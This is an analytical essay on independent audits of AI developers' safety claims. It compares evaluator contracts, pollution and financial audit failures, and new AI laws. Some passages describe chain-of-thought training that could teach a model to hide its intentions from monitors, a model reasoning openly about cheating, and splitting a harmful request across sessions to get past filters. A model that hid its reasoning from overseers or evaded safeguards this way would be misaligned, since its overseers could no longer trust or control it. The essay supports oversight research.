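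The lack of Slack access is probably a bigger loss than it sounds. Teams usually finish a formal document after settling their disagreements, whereas their messages may record who objected and what the team decided not to investigate. An evaluator who reads only the document may never learn which questions to ask. But internal messages also contain personal matters, legal advice and unrelated trade secrets, so a developer can reasonably want some filter. Anthropic excludes a few kinds of information and opens most of the rest, which suggests that developers can filter messages without excluding the whole system.

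OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can obtain statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

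Much of OpenAI's reply is compatible with the criticism. Access to unreleased checkpoints and training data is deep and may let METR and Apollo find problems that no test of a finished model could reveal. But OpenAI's assessors, unlike its employees, can't follow a suspicion from one project to another or ask whomever they like about it. Mowshowitz is pleased that the agreements exist, but notes that OpenAI tied them to its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He reads this as an apparent retreat from a much stronger promise, though he hopes the pilot will be a step toward fulfilling it.

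Apollo's earlier argument also counts against the terms it accepted. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), which Apollo Research published seven weeks before the agreement, argued that meaningful outside testing requires the same access as an employee has. It said that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from a company's own use of a model before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. By the paper's standard, the pilot is still insufficient, and Apollo calls it an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

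### The same questions for every contract

The table compares six of these engagements on the points that matter most to a reader.

| Engagement | What the evaluators could see, and for how long | What the developer could remove | Could the developer stop publication? | Could the evaluators disclose a cut or refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's first sabotage report (October 2025) | Full report, internal review, written and spoken answers; about ten weeks | Confidential information | Not for its conclusions, by informal understanding | Yes, for cuts to Anthropic's report |
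| METR on the Opus 4.6 report (March 2026) | Full report, draft internal review, written answers; about three weeks | Sensitive information | Yes | Yes, for cuts |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) | Internal models and private information from four companies; one-month assessment window | Any non-public information about itself | No, but it could leave silently | Yes for important cuts, no for exits |
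| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring (July to August 2026) | Code, documents and some staff; three weeks | Sensitive information, from a summary that was already broad | The full report stayed private by agreement | No, for cuts |
| METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Almost everything a risk assessment employee sees; continuing | Narrow categories fixed in advance | No | Yes, including whether a cut was justified |
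| Apollo inside OpenAI (from November 2026) | Code, data, checkpoints and approved staff, for agreed questions; four months | Confidential information, including evidence | Apollo may publish its own conclusions | Yes, for both |

The newest agreements between Anthropic and METR and, it seems, between OpenAI and Apollo no longer include a general veto. This is progress, because a veto can suppress a conclusion entirely, while a redaction usually leaves it in place. If Tarn decided that Calder's safeguards were weak, Calder could redact the details of the successful attack, but Tarn's verdict would still appear.

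The power to redact evidence still favours the developer in a dispute. Calder could respond to a critical verdict by claiming that Tarn had misunderstood the test, then refuse to release the redacted details Tarn would need to show that it hadn't. A favourable verdict would rarely lead to such a dispute, since Calder would have no reason to challenge it. Readers of a critical attestation with heavy redactions should therefore give the developer's rebuttal less weight than the attester's finding, unless the developer is willing to release the evidence needed to settle the dispute.

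The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has drawn up a standard called AEF-1, intended for contracts like these. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, its access and the transparency of its work. These three matters come up whether or not the evaluator is embedded in the company, though OpenAI may be right that nobody has settled how an embedded evaluation should work.

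A common minimum would strengthen evaluators in negotiations, because a developer that wanted a general veto would have to find an attester willing to fall below the published standard. It would also help readers, who now have to piece together the terms from appendices, announcements and press reports. Tarn could put the most important terms on the same page as its verdict on Calder without helping anyone attack Calder's assistant. The page would say what Tarn asked to see and didn't get, whether Calder chose the employees Tarn spoke to, how many passages Calder removed, how many statements Calder refused to confirm, and whether Calder could have stopped the page from appearing.

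## Does it matter who chooses and pays the attester?

AI developers usually choose their own evaluators and may also pay them. Listed companies pay their auditors too, and an honest attester might well reach the same verdict whoever was paying. Economists have tested whether the payer affects the verdict, though on factory pollution rather than AI.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in its air and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, the plant hired and paid the auditor. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm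 that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

These safeguards didn't work well. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

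The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants in the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed. Engineers from independent colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

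Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent engineers to re-check plants in the old system. The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, and the engineers found 59 per cent. A reading just under the limit makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. If the auditors' readings had bunched there because plants did only as much as the law required, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too.

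Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. But the new system didn't end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39 per cent of plants just under the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

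These results allow a rough estimate of *d*, the chance that an attester objects to a false claim. In the old system, 44.3 per cent of the re-checked readings across all pollutants broke the limit, and auditors had wrongly passed 28.8 per cent of the total. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they caught only about 35 per cent of violations. The same calculation gives about 86 per cent for the new system. For the hospital manager who starts at 0.70, a favourable statement would justify a belief of 0.78 if the attester had the old system's record, and 0.94 if it had the new system's. The real gap between the systems may be smaller, because emissions vary from week to week and some errors probably cancelled out.

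Average pollution also fell among plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimated reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became. The results convinced Gujarat to adopt random assignment statewide in 2015, using software that gives neither regulators nor auditors any say in who audits whom.

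### A red-team test is harder to repeat than a smokestack reading

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with some checks. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers introduced it for the whole group at once, so they had no randomised comparison for it.

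The flat fee is the easiest change to copy for AI. Someone other than Calder could choose Tarn and pay it the same amount whether it objects or endorses. Calder would then have no easy way to reward a favourable verdict, though it could still offer Tarn other work or hire its staff.

Re-checking a red team's work would be harder than re-checking a pollution reading, which a second engineer can repeat at the same chimney with the same instrument. If a second red team attacks Calder's assistant and fails, it may just be less skilled than Tarn's team. If it succeeds, Tarn's team may have been competent but unlucky. Calder may also have changed the assistant between the two tests. A bonus for matching the second team could even do harm, because Tarn would earn more by predicting what other evaluators usually conclude than by finding something they had all missed.

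Another evaluator could still re-check parts of Tarn's work. It could rescore a random sample of transcripts without seeing Tarn's scores, rerun the successful attack on a saved copy of the model, or confirm that every document Tarn cited exists and supports what Tarn wrote. These checks would catch invented results and careless scoring, which were the main problem in Gujarat. They would be much less likely to catch a judgement that is slightly too generous, which is probably the greater danger with AI evaluators, who have shown no sign of making up data.

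Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so a biased auditor stood out in the statistics. An AI evaluator may complete only a few major assessments a year, each with different questions. Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant or cut off its electricity. If nobody acts on Tarn's objection, Calder has little reason to fix its safeguards, however honest Tarn is.

There is still a reasonable argument for letting developers choose if buyers can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. A developer with excellent safeguards should then want the strictest evaluator it can find, because buyers will give more weight to that evaluator's approval. Suppose instead that the manager can't tell three evaluators apart. They catch 90, 80 and 40 per cent of false claims, and each wrongly objects to 5 per cent of true ones. If an outside body chooses one at random, a favourable statement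 should raise the manager's belief from 0.70 to 0.88. If the manager suspects that Calder picked the most lenient, it should rise only to 0.79. Calder would therefore gain from giving up the choice if its safeguards were good.

### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a mining-waste dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho in Brazil. The collapse killed 270 people and two unborn babies, according to Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026). About four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared the dam stable.

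The most specific public allegation concerns the dam's stability factor, which compares its strength with the forces pushing on it. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD's staff saw that the dam fell short of the required factor and, instead of refusing to sign, used a new and faulty method of calculation that let it pass. The Centre is a campaigning organisation, and its account is not a court finding. If it is right, the inspectors had the evidence they needed and changed the test. Tarn could do something similar by deciding, after seeing the six partial answers, that only complete answers counted as failures.

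In 2019, a TÜV SÜD engineer told Brazilian police that someone at Vale had asked whether the firm was going to sign. He took the question as pressure to sign or risk losing the contract. One would expect commercial pressure to work this way when the client hires the inspector, but the engineer had a strong interest in sharing the blame.

More than seven years after the collapse, the courts have not settled what part commercial pressure played. Criminal hearings began in Brazil on 23 February 2026 and will run into 2027. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026) reports charges against 16 employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD. Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026) reports that in April Brazil's Superior Court of Justice allowed the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fabio Schvartsman, to resume. Prosecutors in Munich expect to finish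 their investigation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

TÜV SÜD has not accepted responsibility. About 1,400 claimants are suing it in Munich for around €600 million, according to their lawyers, Pogust Goodhead (*Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May*, 2026). The court held three days of hearings in May 2026 and has yet to hear technical experts and witnesses. Liability can make an attester more careful, but it is much less useful as a source of information, because a buyer who wanted to know in 2019 whether to trust the firm's other certificates would still be waiting for a judgment.

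### What American inspectors found in audits

Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, but in the United States the PCAOB inspects their work. Its inspectors read the auditor's working papers, interview the staff and report an audit as deficient if the auditor signed without enough evidence. The audit firm has no influence over which audits the inspectors pick.

| Firms | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
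|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

These figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The years are inspection years, and the PCAOB published the latest results on 13 August 2026. Audits of brokerage firms did much worse. PCAOB staff found faults in 66 per cent of those they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

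A deficiency means that the opinion lacked support when the auditor signed it. The opinion may still have been correct, so the Big Four's 8 per cent deficiency rate doesn't mean that 8 per cent of their clients published false accounts. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. The Center represents the audit profession and would naturally stress this. But inspectors can't establish that the other accounts were right. PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explains that they see only what the auditor kept and what the company published, and have no direct access to the company's books or managers.

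The rates don't describe a typical audit either. The PCAOB picks some audits at random but chooses many because they look risky, and it reviews only parts of each one. An AI inspectorate that worked this way could usefully establish whether Tarn had enough evidence for its verdict on Calder, but it couldn't tell the hospital manager how often Tarn misses a dangerous model.

The fall from 20 to 8 per cent may not be entirely due to better audits. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator, the PCAOB, may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 or 17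 per cent, depending on the starting year. The post puts the odds that chance alone produced the Big Four's improvement at about 1 in 14,000.

That calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the audits improved, the inspections became softer, or easier audits were selected for inspection. All four reports carried the same date in 2025, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks, which could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. The post admits that this is speculation about a confidential process, and says that audit committees could ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report.

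An inspector of auditors, like an auditor, needs some protection from the people who choose and pay it. The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI would need it too. If a government that wanted faster AI development could replace that body's board and cut its budget, a fall in the rate of deficiencies it found in audits would be hard to interpret.

### How AI evaluators depend on developers

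METR, Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits. METR has long had a policy of taking no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models and computing credits. The policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since METR doesn't lose a fee when it criticises Anthropic. Donations can replace developers' fees, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see anything worth evaluating. METR has admitted that its relationships with developers made it more cautious in its *Frontier Risk Report*.

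Apollo's agreement with OpenAI creates a different kind of dependence. Committing six people for four months is a lot for a specialist evaluator, whoever pays their salaries. An organisation that has built a team around one developer's systems will find it hard to leave, and may want the pilot to lead to a second contract. Apollo won't necessarily soften its findings, but a reader would want to know how much of its work depends on OpenAI.

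Accenture is a large consulting firm, so it could survive the loss of one assessment contract much more easily than a small assessor could. Its conflict of interest comes from helping companies adopt AI models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A harsh public verdict on one of these models could damage business worth far more to Accenture than the assessment. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen as a warning. The accounting firm earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

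Koivula and Tlaie also warn about evaluators' personal interests. Many people with the right skills have worked for a developer and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for one later. An evaluator who owns shares in Calder has a financial reason to go easy on it, and one who owns shares in a rival has a reason to be harsh, even if Tarn itself takes no money from either company.

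Those who argue for more auditing have interests as well. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the nonprofit AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies but doesn't carry them out. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, partly from current and former employees of AI developers and from the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer that writes standards for auditors to check. The proposal that Brundage and colleagues published the same month had co-authors from METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which could get more work if audits became mandatory. Their arguments may be right, but they should be held to the same standard as the developers'.

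Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a waiting period before moving between developer and audit roles in either direction. For the disclosure, Tarn would only need to add a few lines to its page on Calder, giving its fee, the share of its income that comes from Calder, any free computing it received, and whether anyone on the team owns shares in Calder or a competitor. Disclosure wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, though, and the hospital manager would have to guess how much to discount a verdict from an evaluator that gets 40 per cent of its income from the company it is judging.

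### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading developers pay into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each company would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for evaluators and rotate them after a set period. Evaluators would also have a protected way to report interference.

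This is close to the Gujarat system, and it would stop Calder from using its fee to reward or punish Tarn. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, should start the fund and provide the first money. Developers could then jointly pressure the fund, for example by threatening to stop contributing unless it chose evaluators who avoid awkward questions about training. A compulsory levy would prevent this, though someone would still have to appoint the people who run the fund.

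A government could instead fund evaluations from taxes, which would end evaluators' financial dependence on developers but expose them to political pressure of the kind that the PCAOB may be under. Insurers could require an assessment before covering a developer. Because they pay for accidents, they have good reason to want an accurate report on ordinary losses, but less reason to worry about a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt them anyway. Large customers could also share the cost of an evaluation. If a group of hospitals jointly hired Tarn to examine Calder's assistant, Tarn would want to please the people who rely on its verdict, though it would still need Calder to give it access.

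Philanthropy already pays for much of this work, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable to support a larger profession. Donors also partly choose the questions, and they may care more about catastrophic risks than about the everyday errors that would worry a hospital.

### The shortage of experts

The most practical objection to all these schemes is that there are too few people to choose from. AI auditing needs both technical and governance expertise, and Kahn notes that developers often hire away the few people who have both. Rules on independence make the shortage worse. Suppose five organisations in the world could competently assess Calder's tests on biological weapons. One helped to design the tests, another has staff who left Calder last year, and a third is busy. That leaves two, and a scheme that also required an independent re-check would need both.

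Even so, a random choice between two evaluators would stop Calder from picking the one it preferred, as long as Calder couldn't reject the result. The shortage of evaluators is a stronger argument against strict rotation and long waiting periods, which could exclude the only people able to understand the evidence. For a rare speciality, it may be better to accept an evaluator with a disclosed conflict of interest and have someone without one review their reasoning.

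Brundage proposes combining people from different backgrounds in a team, which could include accountants, security testers, a safety nonprofit and an academic. This would help with the parts of an assessment that don't need rare knowledge. An accountant could check whether Calder reported all twelve attackers, leaving Tarn's biologist free to judge the answers. But the team would still depend on the biologist for the most important judgement, and adding accountants wouldn't make that judgement more independent.

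### What the new laws require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers must retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance.

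The Illinois law creates the arrangement that Gujarat had before the experiment, with a compulsory yearly audit by a firm that the audited company hires. This is still an improvement on voluntary assessment, because a developer can't choose to go without an auditor. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and in principle a plant that failed to submit one risked closure. If Illinois wants to avoid the same result, it should probably start by having someone re-check a random sample of the audits, which would be easier to introduce than a new system of payment.

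The audit also covers compliance, which is narrower than safety. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the internal use of models, among other subjects, and report on each new model before they deploy it. A developer could do all this and still have weak safeguards, so a clean compliance audit would be closer to a procedure statement than to the truth statement a hospital wants. The law also gives employees who raise safety concerns confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. These measures could matter as much as the audit if they reveal undocumented problems.

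California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, on which Illinois based much of its law, don't require annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as a common model and the audit as one of Illinois's main additions. California legislators have also considered bills that deal more directly with who the auditors are. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. But if developers could choose among the approved bodies, the bodies might compete to be the most lenient. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Registration would help the public find out who the auditors are, but it may not make their audits reliable, since Gujarat's auditors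 also had certificates.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It calls for independent outside evaluation of models that could pose systemic risks, with exceptions, including one for developers that searched early and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. This exception is sensible because experts are scarce, but the developer runs the search and so has some influence over whether it succeeds. The code also requires developers to give outside evaluators free access to such models, according to Kahn. This helps small organisations that couldn't afford to run thousands of tests, and it makes them less dependent on a developer's favours if every qualified evaluator gets the same terms.

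The White House Accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its auditor's conclusions can hire a different one or leave the accord without breaking any law. The public could at least notice a change of auditor if each developer named its auditor in advance and had to explain any replacement. Listed companies in the United States already have to report a change of auditor and say whether they had disagreed with the former one.

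## How can a sincere attestation still mislead?

Suppose Calder had no say in choosing Tarn, paid it through a common fund and could not block its report. Tarn could still mislead the hospital manager without meaning to. Calder's staff might give it a wrong answer in good faith, or someone might hand it a forged document. Tarn might examine one product while the hospital buys another. The manager might also read a carefully limited statement as a much stronger one.

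### An honest answer that was wrong

During the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic told METR on the assurance checklist that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought of Claude Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its sabotage report. METR then used the corrected answer in one of its three significant objections, which was that a model trained under such pressure might learn to leave its bad intentions out of its written reasoning.

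The first answer was probably a misunderstanding. Redwood Research suggests in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic had not been clear internally about whether it even wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought (CoT).

METR interviewed only one employee to check the answers. Suppose one in five of the people Tarn could interview at Calder know that a particular answer is wrong and would say so. One interview then has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the error, and ten have a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Ten interviews would take a couple of days, which is little time for that much improvement.

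But interviews work only if somebody knows the truth. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed an error that apparently nobody had noticed for a long time. A technical fault had given the reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of its reinforcement learning episodes. The same fault had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much it had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons.

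Some readers thought the fault was harmless. One commenter on the Redwood post argued that the affected tasks, such as office work, reward a model for finishing the job, so what it wrote beforehand would make no difference. Others replied that a second AI model often does the grading and might well mark down a model that announced it was about to cheat. Anthropic acknowledged in its update that such grading models saw the reasoning in some cases, which partly supports the second view.

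In its August 2026 risk report, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic estimated that it had trained on leaked reasoning in 5.1 per cent of episodes for Mythos Preview, 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 0.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. These figures may not measure the same thing as the 8 per cent figure from April. Anthropic also admitted that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

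METR finished its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in March, before the April disclosure, and the review doesn't mention this fault. METR had promised to update the review if Anthropic changed the public version of the report in a way that materially affected METR's opinions. That promise doesn't clearly cover bad news published in a different document. In July, METR's page for the review still had no note about the fault.

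The news might not have changed METR's verdict, because METR was already uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals. Redwood Research also notes that Anthropic's risk reports don't depend much on a readable chain of thought. But METR had dropped one of its doubts after Anthropic told it that the model generally reasons openly about cheating. A dated note about the news on the review page would let readers decide whether Anthropic's answer still reassures them.

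An attester can find errors that nobody knows about only by repeating some of the work. The Redwood post estimates that someone who inspected 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have caught the fault if they knew to look for exposed reasoning. The arithmetic supports this. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,200. Rarer faults are much harder to find. If 0.2 per cent of episodes were faulty, 100 samples would miss the fault 82 per cent of the time, and Tarn would need about 1,500 for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

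The post also describes an automated test that could cover a very large sample. The test changes the chain of thought, keeps the rest of the episode the same, and checks whether the reward changes. If it does, the reward code must have access to the reasoning. Calder could run this test in front of Tarn without explaining how it trains its models.

### The €1.9 billion that did not exist

Wirecard, a German payments company, was one of the thirty companies in the country's main share index when it collapsed in June 2020. It claimed to hold €1.9 billion in trust accounts, first in Singapore and later at two banks in the Philippines. The money did not exist, though the audit firm EY had given Wirecard clean opinions for years.

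The Financial Times reported that EY did not ask the bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money for more than three years. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard itself. A screenshot from the company is almost no evidence against fraud (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), because a company without the money can forge one.

An ordinary check would have exposed the fraud. The auditor writes to the bank at an address it has found independently, and the bank replies directly to the auditor. The independent address matters because fraudsters can also fake a reply. In 2020 EY received papers that seemed to come from the two Philippine banks, but the banks declared them false and blamed junior employees. An auditor who is still unsure can ask the company to move some of the money into an account the auditor can check, since a transfer is much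 harder to fake than a document.

Although a fraud had deceived EY, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, concluded in 2023 that the firm had also breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016 to 2018. APAS fined EY €500,000, fined five individual auditors, and barred the firm for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest companies.

Tarn should therefore collect evidence from its source whenever it can. It could copy the red-team transcripts from Calder's servers instead of accepting a folder from Calder's safety team. To find out whether Calder tested thirty attackers and reported only twelve, it could write to the experts or check whom Calder's finance department paid that month. A dishonest safety team that deleted the other eighteen transcripts would probably forget to delete the invoices. The nearest equivalent to moving the money is to repeat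 an attack on the live assistant and see whether Calder's safeguards stop it.

These checks have limits, because Calder controls most of its own records and no bank holds a second copy.

### The right verdict on the wrong product

Tarn could test Calder's assistant perfectly and still mislead the hospital about the product it is buying. Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion reached by judging a whole system from only a part or a simplified version of it.

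Calder might sell three versions of its assistant and submit the one that behaves best. Tarn's verdict on that version would be correct, but Calder might advertise it as a verdict on "our assistant", and the hospital might buy a cheaper version that Tarn never assessed.

Tarn's attestation could also mislead if Tarn tests the right version but Calder later changes its settings. For example, the hospital's microbiologists might complain that the assistant keeps refusing ordinary questions about infections, and Calder might respond by switching off the biology filter for hospital accounts. Tarn's statement about the filter would then no longer describe the assistant the hospital uses.

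Components that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. Calder's filter might check each message separately and block every dangerous request in Tarn's test. The assistant's ability to recall earlier conversations might also be harmless on its own. Together they would let an attacker split one dangerous request into ten innocent ones over a week and then ask the assistant to combine its answers.

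Anthropic discovered a large gap of this sort in its own safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company's bioweapon filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

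Anthropic later had an AI model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms, and the company has since raised its assessment of that month's risk from "very low" to "low". No outside attester was involved in this mistake, but an evaluator who tested the public product that winter and then vouched for the company would have made the same one.

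Brundage and colleagues propose letting a finding lapse when its assumptions fail, but this works only if the list of assumptions is complete. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report listed the claims on which its verdict for other near-future models depended. METR objected that the list should also include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because another developer might guard against sabotage less thoroughly. The 2025 report had included that condition. With it on the list, a reader who learned of such a customer would know to stop relying on the verdict.

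Readers can also apply a verdict to models it never covered. In May 2026 METR agreed that there was very little risk from automated research, but only for Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. Anthropic had already announced the more capable Mythos Preview when METR published this verdict. In August Anthropic raised its broader estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A legislator who remembered only that METR had agreed the risk was very low would be out of date, even though neither event proves METR wrong about Opus 4.6. METR avoided part of this problem in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which it describes as "entity-based rather than model-specific", meaning it assesses how a whole company uses its AI agents.

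Automatic expiry has two practical difficulties. If every small update ended an attestation, Calder's would lapse within days and readers would learn to ignore expiry notices, so Tarn has to specify which changes count, such as a new model, a change to a filter or a new group of users. The second difficulty is that Tarn may not hear about a change. Anthropic didn't know about the gap on its contractor platforms, so it could not have reported it. Tarn should ask for accounts of every type that Calder offers and send a few test requests from them each day. If the hospital's filter stopped working, Tarn would find out by the next morning.

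### A stronger sentence than the attester wrote

Accountants have worried since the 1970s about the "expectation gap", the difference between what the public thinks an audit means and what auditors think they have promised. Many people expect an auditor to find all fraud, or take a clean opinion as a sign that the company is a good investment.

Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher, studied the gap in New Zealand in 1993 and attributed only about a third of it to unreasonable expectations. About half came from standards that asked less of auditors than the public could reasonably expect, and the rest came from auditors who fell short of existing standards. So when readers expect more than an attester delivered, the attester may be at fault. If a hospital expects Tarn to have checked whether Calder's patch works, that expectation is reasonable, and Tarn should change its work instead of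 adding a disclaimer.

Disclaimers may not help much. In a 2012 experiment in Germany, Anna Gold and colleagues gave some participants only the auditor's opinion and others the full report, with its standard paragraphs on what auditors and managers are responsible for. The explanations did not narrow the gap between how auditors and readers understood those responsibilities. Readers might pay more attention to a particular fact about the company than to standard paragraphs, which are easy to skip, but the experiment didn't test that.

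Certificates for management systems are especially easy to misread. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company, certified its quality system. The certificate allowed the manufacturer to put Europe's CE mark on its implants, and patients could reasonably take that mark as a sign that someone had tested the implants. The manufacturer's staff hid the silicone before the inspectors' announced visits. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to visit unannounced or to examine the implants, but must act on signs that something is wrong.

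ISO 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers management systems for AI. To get a certificate, a company has to show an outside certifier that it has policies on AI, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, makes particular people responsible and corrects its faults. The certificate is useful because a company that does none of these things is unlikely to be careful about anything else. But the standard sets no limit on how often a model may help someone build a weapon, so a developer with weak safeguards could still be certified if it manages them systematically.

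Anthropic announced its ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025. Four months later it released its first models with filters against biological weapons, but the filters did not run on its contractor platforms. The certifier may have done its job well, because a good management system doesn't prevent every fault. But a buyer who took the certificate as proof that the filters ran everywhere would have been wrong for eleven months. If Calder gets a certificate, it should say that the certificate covers how it manages AI, and not mention it in any sentence about expert attackers.

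### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels would let readers quickly see how strong an attestation is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels. They say an auditor may need to examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. The table applies the four levels to Calder, using illustrative examples of access and durations.

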